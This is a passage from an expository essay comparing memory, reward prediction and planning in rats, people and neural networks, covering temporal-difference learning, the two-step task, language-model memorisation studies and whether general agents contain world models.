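The rat experiments are harder to explain as a simple stimulus-response link. Zhou, Hohmann and Crystal (2012), in *Rats answer an unexpected question after incidental encoding*, taught rats to turn one way in a T-shaped maze if they had found food in its stem and the other way if they had not. The same rats also foraged in five other arms, normally without being offered a choice of turns afterwards. Zhou and colleagues unexpectedly offered the choice twice, once after the rats had foraged with food and once after they had foraged without it, and the rats mostly chose correctly. The researchers then silenced the CA3 region of the hippocampus with a local anaesthetic. The rats could still choose correctly when they expected the choice, but not when it was unexpected. If the rats had relied on a single link from having just eaten to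 a turn, silencing CA3 would have impaired both choices or neither.

In a 2024 study that Zentall describes, Sheridan and colleagues gave rats lists of 4 to 11 odours and rewarded them for picking the third from the end. The same rats also foraged in a maze without odours. Then, just once, the researchers covered the food in the maze with scented lids and afterwards offered the rats a choice between two of the scents. Every rat that took part picked the third-last. Zentall infers that the rats replayed the list, but a running store of the last three odours would also explain their choices. The familiar scents may have prompted the rats to prepare for a test, so *Replay of incidentally encoded novel odors in the rat* describes a repeat with entirely new ones. In Indiana University's *What do rats remember?* (2026), rats kept apart two interleaved lists from two settings, even across a 30-minute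 gap. They had trained for that test, so it is better evidence of how much they retain than of whether they can use a memory for a test they didn't expect.

### What a network's weights retain

Training changes a neural network's weights, which are dispositions like the cat's two numbers. A network has so many weights that they can also store particular strings of text. Outputting a string does not prove that the weights store it, since a model that outputs the value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it.

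Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by compression. If a model gives a text probability p, a standard coding method can write the text in about −log₂ p bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that captures the general patterns of the data:

memorised bits = log₂ max(p_trained, p_reference) − log₂ p_reference

If a sentence takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model alone and 50 when the trained model is used as well, the trained model stores 150 bits about that sentence beyond the general patterns.

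"How much do language models memorize?" measured capacity by training small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 symbols drawn from a set of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. The amount memorised grew with the data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

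On real text, memorisation rose until the models were full, then fell as they learned reusable patterns. With enough text, and with duplicates removed, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages that were not in it. Morris and colleagues also predict that, for models trained on at least 100 tokens per weight, a standard test of whether an average passage was in the training data will do no better than guessing, even though the passage changed the weights. This prediction does not apply to passages that occur many times.

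The figure of 3.6 does not hold for every network. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used a similar method on small transformers that learned random labels, and found about 0.785 bits per weight. They also trained models on division in a number system that wraps round at a prime. Some models had room to memorise every training example but learned the general rule straight away, because for them the rule was quicker to learn. Larger models memorised first and generalised later. Spare capacity therefore does not determine whether a network will memorise or generalise.

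### Using an item seen once

Facts stored in a model's weights are often tied to the form in which they appeared in training. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-3 on invented descriptions of invented people. When given a description that had preceded the name in training, the model produced the name 99.9% of the time, but it scored zero in the reverse direction. When the statement was in the prompt instead, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed it almost perfectly.

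Changing the training can fix the failure, though perhaps not by teaching the model a single fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid words in the training text and had models fill them in. A model with 4 billion weights then reversed 45% of facts about fictional celebrities, but none when training never required it to produce the person's name. The model appeared to store a fact and its reverse separately, although the probes could have detected only a simple, linear connection between them.

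A transformer can use a statement in its input without any change to its weights. For each position in the text, the network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and for the current position it also computes a query. It scores each earlier position by how well its key matches the query, and gives it a share of attention proportional to exp(score). If one position out of ten scores 5 and the rest score 0, that position receives 94% of the attention, and its value dominates what the current position takes in. The network learns the matching procedure in training and applies it to whatever items the input contains. If the input includes "Plato taught Aristotle", the network can use that sentence to answer a question about either the teacher or the pupil. It loses this form of memory once the text leaves the input.

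*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an added store could make up for that. The models learned codebooks that paired input symbols with output symbols. A model could recite a codebook, and encode with it when the definition was in the input. Without the definition, it almost always failed on pairs it had never used for encoding in training. The researchers then placed relevant past episodes in the input, mixed with irrelevant ones, and the models did very well.

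The store helped less in other conditions. Models whose training included no examples of using one part of a text to answer a question in another reached only about 6% on the codebooks. In a maze, agents with the store did better at finding objects that had never been their goal, but still failed often. The researchers chose the relevant episodes themselves, so the experiment does not show that a system can find the right record on its own.

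A cached value therefore "memorises" only in the sense that past outcomes have changed it. A language model's weights also store some specific strings, but the model often reproduces them only in the form used in training. Text in the input is a record in the full sense while it remains there, and an external store can keep the record after that, if something retrieves the right entry. Jays and rats both remember particular events, but the rats' answers to unexpected questions are better evidence than the jay findings that an animal can use such a memory in a way it had not prepared for.

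## Expecting reward and expecting what will happen

An animal's memory of where food was is useful mainly for predicting where food will be. But an animal can expect things to go well without expecting anything in particular. A rat that runs faster as it nears the end of a maze may expect wheat in the left-hand box, or it may just expect something good because that part of the maze has usually led to reward. A single stored number is enough for the vaguer expectation, but expecting wheat in the left-hand box requires information about which events follow which.

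### How value spreads back through a maze

The simulated cat's rule covers only responses that succeed or fail at once. In a maze, most moves earn nothing and the food comes at the end. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 1988, deals with the delay by storing a value V for every place. After each move from a place s to a place s′, the learner changes the value of the place it has just left:

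V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward received on that move, α is the learning rate, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the new place, minus the value the learner expected. The learner corrects each guess using the next one, so it does not have to wait for the end of the maze.

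Suppose a maze takes three moves, from the start to a hall, from the hall to a left arm, and from the left arm to a west box with food worth 1. Let α be 0.5, γ be 0.9, and every initial value be zero. The box's value stays at zero because the trip ends there.

| After trip | Start | Hall | Left arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
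| 10 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| In the long run | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first trip only the last move brings a reward, so only the left arm gains value. On the second trip the move from the hall to the left arm brings no food, but it leads to a place now worth 0.5, so the hall's value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. On the third trip some value reaches the start. An animal could learn Turchin's route from A to Z by this kind of chaining, without any search.

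The prediction error moves as well. On the first trip the food produces an error of 1, but by the tenth it produces almost none. If someone then takes the food away, the error at the box is about −1. Dopamine neurons in monkeys behave similarly. At first they respond to unexpected juice, and later to the signal that precedes it. When expected juice doesn't arrive, they briefly stop firing. Many neuroscientists therefore think that dopamine carries the prediction error.

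The hall's final value of 0.9 is an accurate prediction, but only of reward. It would be the same if the hall led in one move to a portion worth 0.9, or if the box held water for a thirsty rat.

### Three systems in one maze

The maze now also has a right arm, which leads from the hall to an east box that holds a smaller portion worth 0.5. Three learners have explored the whole maze thoroughly, and each has to choose between the two doors in the hall.

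The learner with cached values has learned a value for each door by the same kind of rule, 0.9 for the left door and 0.45 for the right.

Another learner uses the successor representation, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. It stores a table of how often it can expect to reach each place after a given action, with later arrivals counting for less. The left door's row contains 1 for the left arm and 0.9 for the west box, and the right door's row contains 1 for the right arm and 0.9 for the east box. The learner separately stores the reward it has found in each place. To calculate a door's value, it multiplies each number in the door's row by the reward stored for that place and adds the results. The left door comes to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the right door to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The learner can learn the table by the temporal-difference rule, with arrivals in place of rewards.

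The planner stores single steps, such as "the left door leads to the left arm" and "the left arm leads to the west box". To choose, it follows the steps from each door to the food at the end and discounts the food's value, which also gives 0.9 and 0.45.

All three go left, and watching them in the unchanged maze would not show which was which. So the experimenter swaps the two portions, then carries each learner straight to the boxes to see what is in them. The planner and the learner with the successor representation each change two stored rewards, and both go right at the next choice. The learner with cached values has not gone through either door since the swap, so its door values are unchanged and it goes left. That trip does not change the left door's value either, because the left arm is still worth 1 when the learner enters it. Over further trips the left door's value sinks towards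 0.45, the right door's old value, but never falls below it. Unless the learner sometimes tries the right door at random, it will keep choosing wrongly.

Next the experimenter puts the portions back, blocks the passage from the left arm to the west box, and places each learner in the left arm so that it discovers the block. The planner deletes one step from its list, finds that the left door no longer leads to food, and goes right. The learner with cached values lowers its value for the left arm but not for the left door. The successor representation fails in a similar way. Its row for the left arm changes, but its row for the left door still gives 0.9 for the west box until the learner has gone through that door again.

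| System | First choice after the food is swapped | First choice after the passage is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | left (wrong) | left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | right (correct) | left (wrong) |
| Planner | right (correct) | right (correct) |

The table's two revaluation tests separate capacities that are easy to confuse, although a learner that rehearsed trips in simulation before choosing could do better than its row suggests. The successor representation carries information about which places come next, so it predicts events as well as reward. It doesn't plan, because it never forms a sequence of actions. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues gave people both kinds of test. People adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed paths, which suggests that they rely partly on something like the successor representation.

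### Rats that learned a maze without food

Experiments on rats led psychologists to distinguish these kinds of prediction long before anyone had written down the rules. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end from the first day, and a second group only from the seventh. The second group made many errors until the day after they first found food, when their errors fell sharply to about the first group's level.

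Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a longer maze of 14 choice points. One group always found food, one never did, and one found it only from the eleventh day. By the twelfth day this last group did as well as the group that had always found food. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the layout all along but had lacked a reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

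A single meal should not have had this effect on a learner that uses the temporal-difference rule above. If value spreads back by one place per trip, it takes 14 trips to spread back through 14 choice points. A variant of the rule lets the final reward strengthen every move of the trip at once, but it also strengthens the wrong turns the rat made.

Stimulus-response theorists had several replies. Unfed rats did get some reward, since reaching the end got them out of the maze, and their errors fell a little before any food appeared. Clark Hull, the leading stimulus-response theorist of the 1940s, came to hold that even a small reward builds up a habit, while the size of the reward mainly affects how strongly the habit shows. Suppose that leaving the maze gives a correct turn a value of 0.05, against 0 for a dead end. Under the simulated cat's choice rule with τ at 0.5, the rat takes the correct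 turn 52% of the time, so it appears to have learned almost nothing. If finding food then multiplies the values by 20, the rat takes the correct turn 88% of the time without having learned anything more about the layout.

A multiplier like this needs an existing preference to work on. In 1949 John Seward let rats explore a T-shaped maze, with one white arm and one black arm, for 30 minutes without food. When he then put food in one of the arms, they learned to choose that arm much faster than rats that had not explored. Neither arm had been better during the exploration, so there was no preference to multiply. However, familiarity with the maze may partly explain why the rats learned faster.

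Hull also proposed that fragments of the eating response, such as chewing, become linked to cues earlier in the maze and produce inner stimuli that help guide the next turn. This can explain a good deal. But an inner stimulus that arises before the food and differs according to which food is coming carries information about a future event, so Hull's reply includes much of what Tolman wanted.

Latent learning is good evidence that rats learn more than cached values, but weaker evidence that they plan. A rat that had built up a successor table while exploring the maze could work out the value of every turn without planning, once it learned the reward in the last box.

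### Making the food worthless

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) changed the value of the food rather than the maze. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. Then, with the lever out of reach, they made the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods, until the rats refused it. Finally, they returned the lever but gave no food, so the rats could not learn anything new about what pressing the lever produced.

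Rats pressed a lever less if they had come to dislike the food it used to produce than if they had come to dislike the food they got for free. Both groups had been ill, and both had eaten both foods in the same chamber, so neither a general loss of appetite nor a dislike of the chamber can explain the difference. A cached value for pressing cannot explain it either, because the rats had not pressed the lever since the food became unpleasant. They must have stored which food the lever produced.

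Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a version in which each animal has two levers that bring pellets of different flavours. A general change in motivation should affect both levers equally, so a preference for the lever whose pellets the animal still likes is clearer evidence. They call this kind of revaluation the traditional gold standard for showing that an animal has a simple model of what its actions lead to. A single link from "press" to "this food", combined with a current dislike of the food, is enough to pass the test. The successor representation would also pass.

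The result also depends on practice. Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses adjusted to the change, while rats trained with 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. Akam and colleagues summarise later research as showing that learned actions are at first sensitive to the value of their outcome, but can lose that sensitivity after extensive training under suitable conditions. The two kinds of behaviour require different brain regions. The effect of overtraining has been harder to find in people, and in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it.

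This order of events is hard to reconcile with Thorndike's view that animals start with habits and have little else. Adams's rats seem to have expected a particular food at first and later pressed the lever out of habit. A rat may therefore foresee the result of pressing the lever in the first week of training but no longer do so by the fourth.

### The two-step task

An experimenter can make a food worthless only once per animal. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task in which the value of the outcomes changes slightly on every trial, so each person provides hundreds of small revaluation tests.

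Seventeen people each did 201 trials. At the first step they chose between two options, A and B, marked with Tibetan characters. Option A led to, say, a pink screen on 70% of trials and a blue screen on the other 30%, while B did the reverse. On each screen they chose between two further options, each with its own chance of paying money. The chances of payment drifted slowly, but the 70% and 30% stayed fixed.

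The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses A, lands unexpectedly on the blue screen and wins. The law of effect makes A more likely next time, because A was followed by a reward. But someone who uses the percentages will notice that blue has become more attractive and that B is the usual way to get there. If the win raises the estimated worth of blue from 0.5 to 0.7, and pink stays at 0.5, then

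- A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56,
- B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64.

The better choice is now B, although A has just paid. The two strategies therefore predict different patterns in how often people repeat their first choice:

| Last trial | Simple model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | repeats more | repeats more |
| Common transition, no win | switches more | switches more |
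| Rare transition, win | repeats more | switches more |
| Rare transition, no win | switches more | repeats more |

People did some of both. Wins made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, an effect that was positive in 14 of the 17 people. The reversal after rare transitions was also significant across the group, and was positive in 10 people. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the two kinds of value, the median weight was 61% on the model-free values and 39% on the model-based ones. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, where many researchers had expected purely model-free prediction errors. People whose choices relied more on model-based values also had more model-based signals there.

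Later work has found the mixture again. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, for instance, reports it in people with alcohol use disorder. But people who can plan do not always show it, so its absence is poor evidence that someone cannot plan. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, neither patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe nor healthy controls showed any evidence of model-based planning on the two-step task, though every group chose better than chance. On a harder task, the board game Four-in-a-Row, the patients searched less far ahead than the controls.

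The presence of the model-based pattern in the two-step task doesn't show that someone is planning either. Only the rewards change in this task, while the transitions stay the same, so the successor representation should produce the pattern without following any sequence of steps. Simpler methods can produce it too.

### Habits that pass for plans

Akam and colleagues first asked whether planning wins more rewards in the original task. In simulations with the best possible settings, a model-based learner won on 55.7% of trials, a simple model-free learner on 55.8%, and random choice on 50%. A thirsty mouse therefore has little reason to make the effort to plan, though people who know how the task works may do so anyway.

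They therefore studied a simpler version suited to animals. Action A leads to place *a* on 80% of trials and to place *b* on the rest, and action B does the reverse. There is no choice at the second step. One place gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap occasionally. Planning is worthwhile here, because a learner that plans wins on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for the simple model-free learner.

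The change also makes the simple learner look like a planner. The learner ignores whether a transition was common or rare, yet in the usual analysis it repeats its choices in the model-based pattern. This happens because its strong preferences are usually for the correct action, and correct actions are more often followed by a common transition with a win, or a rare transition without one. The learner repeats its choice after those trials because it already strongly preferred that action, but in the analysis this looks like a response to what happened on the trial. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a correction suggested earlier, which takes account of whether each choice was correct, removes this false sign of planning.

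It does not remove the next one. Imagine a learner that treats the outcome of the last trial as a cue and has four links:

- a win at *a*: choose A,
- no win at *a*: choose B,
- a win at *b*: choose B,
- no win at *b*: choose A.

This works like Suppes's rat, except that it uses the last outcome instead of the last turn. Model-free reward learning can produce all four links, and they stay correct however often the two places swap. After a rare transition from A to *b* and a win, the learner switches to B, as a planner would. It passes the corrected analysis but fails a longer one that looks several trials back, because its choice depends only on the last trial, while a planner's also depends on earlier trials, whose influence fades gradually.

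Akam and colleagues' other imitator is better. It tracks the probability that *a* is currently the good place. If that probability is 50%, a win at *a* raises it to 80%, and a second win there raises it to 94%, ignoring the small chance of a swap in between. The learner then chooses by habit, picking A when *a* is probably good and B when *b* is. The influence of past trials on its choices fades in much the same way as it does for a planner, and it wins as often as a planner does. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the two in simulated data by fitting complete models of both and comparing how probable each made the choices.

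This learner does predict something, because its estimate carries information about where the next reward is likely to be. But it never computes where A leads. It gets the right answer from a habit it already has, and that habit would be wrong if the transitions were reversed.

Such imitation takes long practice, and most participants in the human studies had only a few hundred trials. Akam and colleagues think the evidence that people use model-based strategies is strong when the experimenters have explained the task in advance, and they worry more about overtrained animals. The same caution applies to *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), which gave an early language model the task in written form and concluded from its choices that the model relied on a deliberate, model-based approach. Choices alone support that conclusion only weakly, especially since the model's training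 text may well have included descriptions of the task.

### A network trained only by reward

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, gave a version of the stripped-down task to a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one moment to the next. At each moment the network received the current observation and its last action and reward. A model-free reward rule adjusted the network's weights over many episodes. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network.

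In all eight training runs, the network's choices showed the model-based pattern. Its weights could no longer change during the test, so the law of effect was not adjusting its choices, and whatever it learned from one trial to the next was held in its internal activity. In effect, a slow learning rule had given the network a faster and quite different learning procedure. The network's prediction errors closely followed those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and had no measurable relation to those of a model-free one.

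Researchers have disagreed about what the network learned. *Been There, Done That* (2018) says that an earlier version learned to execute model-based control, and calls this remarkable given its training. But *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), which introduced that earlier version, says that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the situation could make the same choices, and suggests that the network probably works this way.

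The 2018 paper argues that the influence of rewards from several trials back rules out an alternative, model-free mechanism. That argument works against the learner with four links, but not against the learner that keeps a running estimate, because past rewards also have a gradually fading influence on it.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained a new network of this type to look more closely. For every trial, they took the logarithm of the odds that it would choose one action over the other, and plotted how much each outcome changed this number from each starting value. Different strategies produce different plots. A standard model-based learner stores a separate value for each of the two places, whereas the running estimate is a single belief about both. The network's plot resembled that of the running estimate,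 not those of the model-based learners. The match was imperfect because the order of past events also had a slight effect. Partway through training, the network resembled no known strategy.

Animals did not match the standard models either. Ji-An and colleagues fitted very small networks to rats' choices and found that a reward after a rare transition tended to push the rats towards indifference between the two actions. None of the usual model-free, model-based or Bayesian accounts predicts this.

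Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, could not identify the strategy from choices alone, even with 18 mice and more than 180,000 trials. Once they allowed for the mice learning more from rewards than from the absence of reward, a model-based learner and a running estimate fitted the choices about equally well. They therefore measured dopamine. After a reward at one of the two ports, the dopamine response to the other port was lower on the next trial. This fits a learner with a single belief about both ports, because a learner with separate values would not lower the value of a port it had not visited.

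They also stimulated dopamine neurons directly. Doing this just after a mouse's first choice made the mouse more likely to repeat that choice. Stimulation when the mouse learned whether it had won a reward had no effect on its next choice, although real rewards at that moment had a strong effect. So in this task, a reward influences the next choice mainly by giving the mouse evidence about which port is giving rewards, rather than by strengthening the action it just took.

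Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced most of this with a two-part network. The first part learned to predict the next observation, and the second learned from reward which action to take, using the first part's activity as input. Together they showed the model-based pattern. However, the network predicted the next observation only after selecting an action, and used the prediction only in training. It had expectations about what would happen, but did not compare possible actions by their expected consequences.

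This makes it likely, though not certain, that Wang and colleagues' network also infers which place is giving reward and responds by habit. A planner could use the same single belief about the two places instead of separate values. As long as the transitions are fixed, the difference between its values for A and B would depend only on that belief, and a habit tied to the belief could reproduce its choices exactly. Neither the plots nor the dopamine signals would then distinguish the planner from the habit.

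The network's training gives a further reason to doubt that it plans. In the 2016 version, the transition probabilities were the same in every episode, so the link from "*a* is giving reward" to "choose A" was always right, and the network had nothing to gain by working it out afresh. If the transitions were reversed in some episodes, a single fixed link would fail, but the network could still learn one habit for each arrangement. Learning separate habits becomes impractical when every episode has a new maze. *Learning to reinforcement learn* cites 2007 work by Roman Ilin and colleagues, in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming, a method of calculating the values of places from a map.

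Designers can also build in part of the system. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, a recurrent network can give up a little reward to consult a separate module, which may recall a memory or simulate a future action and return the result as input. Trained on reward, the network learns when a simulation is worth the reward it gives up, but the simulator itself was supplied from the start.

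## Whether success at many goals requires a model of the world

A system with one goal in an unchanging environment can manage with habits, and adding habits lets it handle a few more situations. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from direct loops between perception and action. He held that the world is its own best model, so a robot that senses its surroundings at every moment does not need an internal description of them. For example, a robot that turns away whenever it senses a wall can cross a cluttered room without a map.

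In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must have learned if it succeeds at many tasks. They proved that, under certain assumptions, anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment responds to each action. They concluded that no training method can produce a general agent without also producing a world model, however the agent works inside.

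### What an agent's choices reveal

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can always tell which one it is in. When the agent takes an action, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

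The simplest goals require the agent to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth is the number of these simple goals it combines in sequence. For example, "Eventually get to the kitchen, then start the dishwasher at the next step" has depth 2. If a goal offers alternatives joined by "or", its depth is that of the deepest alternative.

The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must achieve it with probability 0.6 or more. For an agent that meets this standard on every goal up to depth n, Richens and colleagues proved that its choices determine each P with an error of at most

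√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 201 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 201 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |

An agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible one at depth 201 reveals as much as a perfect agent at depth 51. Even a mediocre agent therefore needs an accurate model for long goals. In the last row, the error of 0.02 is twice the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard while knowing almost nothing about rare events.

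The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose that a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. The experimenter tells the agent to do one of two things:

- start with action a, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times, or
- start with action b, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

After its first action, the agent can only keep going back to the door and pushing, so it can't influence the count. A perfect agent therefore starts with the action that goes with the likelier result. When k is 2, the door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 62% chance of opening more often, so the agent starts with b. When k is 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it starts with a. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3.

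An agent with a δ of 0.4 might switch when k is 2, because 38% is more than 0.6 times 62%. The estimate would then be 0.2. More attempts reduce the effect of such mistakes. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result, so a goal of depth 51 allows 25 attempts and one of depth 201 allows 100.

Richens and colleagues also proved that no such method works for agents that are optimal only for goals they must achieve at the very next step. Such an agent needs to know which action gives the best chance of success, but not how good that chance is. Its choices therefore show at most that one action is no worse than another, and each probability could still be anything from 0 to 1. The simulated cat in the puzzle box is an agent of this kind. The learner with cached values in the maze pursues a distant reward, but it has only one goal,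 so the main theorem doesn't apply to it either.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average.

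This experiment is weaker support for the general claim than it seems. Every agent in it chose its actions using an explicit model it had learned from its wandering. The method had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that an agent's choices can reveal a model it has. It does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

The theorem also assumed an agent that never acts at random and always knows the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions, but if the agent can act at random, the proof needs δ to be below one half. This is because an agent that tosses a coin between a and b will achieve at least half of the best possible success on every either-or goal, whatever the door is like, so its choices would give no information about the door.

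The extension to partial observation is odder, because it holds even if all the states look the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that can't tell where it is can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. Its only real decision is the first one, which depends on the door's probability. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, and that a penalty for taking too long might also break it.

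Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals, each with only two alternatives, are enough. One is for the door either to open on the next push or to stay shut several times in a row. The sticky door has a 30% chance of opening on the next push, a 34% chance of staying shut three times in a row and a 24% chance of staying shut four times. A perfect agent therefore aims for three failures rather than one success, but for one success rather than four failures. These two choices alone show that the door's chance of opening is between about 28% and 32%.

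### A model in the policy and a model in use

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. An agent that is only a lookup table, like Block's conversation machine, shows the difference. For the goals about the door, with k running from 0 to 10, its table of first actions would read b, b, b, a, a, a, a, a, a, a, a. Anyone can recover the 0.3 by counting the b's, but the agent never does this, and never works out what pushing the door leads to.

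The theorem is therefore more informative about training than about mechanism. Whoever or whatever produced that table needed enough evidence to tell a door that opens 30% of the time from one that opens 50% of the time. No training method can avoid this requirement, so an agent cannot be both general and ignorant of its environment. This constrains Brooks's programme but does not refute his central claim. He objected to explicit descriptions of the world that a robot consults before it acts, and a policy can carry information about the world without containing such a description.

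Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 proof, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", is often cited for a similar conclusion. Richens and colleagues reply that it shows only, under strong assumptions, that a good regulator responds in a fixed way to each state. By that standard, a regulator that gives the same response to every state would also count as a "model". Their own theorem is a clear improvement because the recovered probabilities are enough to simulate the environment.

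The proof's assumptions may not fit animals or robots very well. The agent must be able to return repeatedly to the same door and find it unchanged, but real doors wear out, and a rat that falls into the wrong hole can't try again. The proof also uses peculiar goals, such as opening a door at most three times out of ten, which nothing in a rat's life rewards. Richens and colleagues point out that they use only a small subset of the possible goals and that other sets of simple tasks probably also suffice. That may be right, but someone would have to show that the tasks an actual animal or network performs make up such a set.

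Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026) writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use the term for learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and that even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a world model. If every successful policy counts as containing one, Brooks is wrong by definition. The more interesting question is whether a trained network holds information about its world in a form that the rest of the network uses, and answering it requires looking inside the network.

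### A board inside a game-playing network

The best-known early evidence that some networks learn a model of the world comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip their opponent's discs. In *Emergent world representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and others trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from records that listed only the moves of each game. The network never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could use probes to read the contents of the squares from its internal activity. When they changed this activity so that a disc appeared to have the other colour, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, which indicates that it used its representation of the board to predict moves.

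Richens and colleagues would not count a representation of the current board as a world model, because they use the term only for something that predicts what follows an action. Othello-GPT still computes the consequences of moves, since it must work out which discs each move flips to keep its board up to date. But it may do this only for moves already in the record, and a planner has to do it for moves that nobody has made yet.

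### Good routes from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that the usual tests for such representations are too easy. In one of their examples, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are so rarely full. A high rate of legal moves therefore doesn't show that a program represents the board.

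A better test compares different histories that lead to the same situation. If two taxi rides have reached the same corner and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. A network that represents the taxi's location should accept the same continuations for each ride.

Vafa and colleagues applied this test to transformers trained on rides through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each ride listed the origin, the destination and then every turn, such as north or south-west. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, another on the shortest routes after varying street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. They then forced some detours by replacing the transformer's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

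| Training rides | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same continuations after both rides | Valid routes with 10% of turns forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 6% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 4% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Without detours, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible, even though its training data didn't include those pairs of origin and destination. When the researchers forced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. The network trained on random walks did much better, but with 75% of turns forced, only about half of its routes were valid.

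Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. They had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional random errors did not seem to explain these streets, because when they inserted such errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The researchers found a similar split in Othello. A network trained on invented games and one trained on championship games did about equally well on the older tests. The network trained on invented games also passed the new tests and kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves. The network trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it failed as soon as the researchers forced a move.

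In *What has a foundation model found?* (2025), Vafa and others reported the same kind of gap in physics. Transformers trained to predict planets' orbits did not apply Newton's mechanics when adapted to related problems. The researchers also found that such networks tend to lump together situations that allow the same next moves, which is enough to predict legal moves but leaves out other information about the situation.

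These results are consistent with the theorem, because getting to a destination is a goal of depth 1, and the bound allows any error at that depth. But they show that a network can find excellent routes to thousands of destinations without a coherent map, as long as nothing forces it off the routes it has learned.

### A good map that the network sometimes misreads

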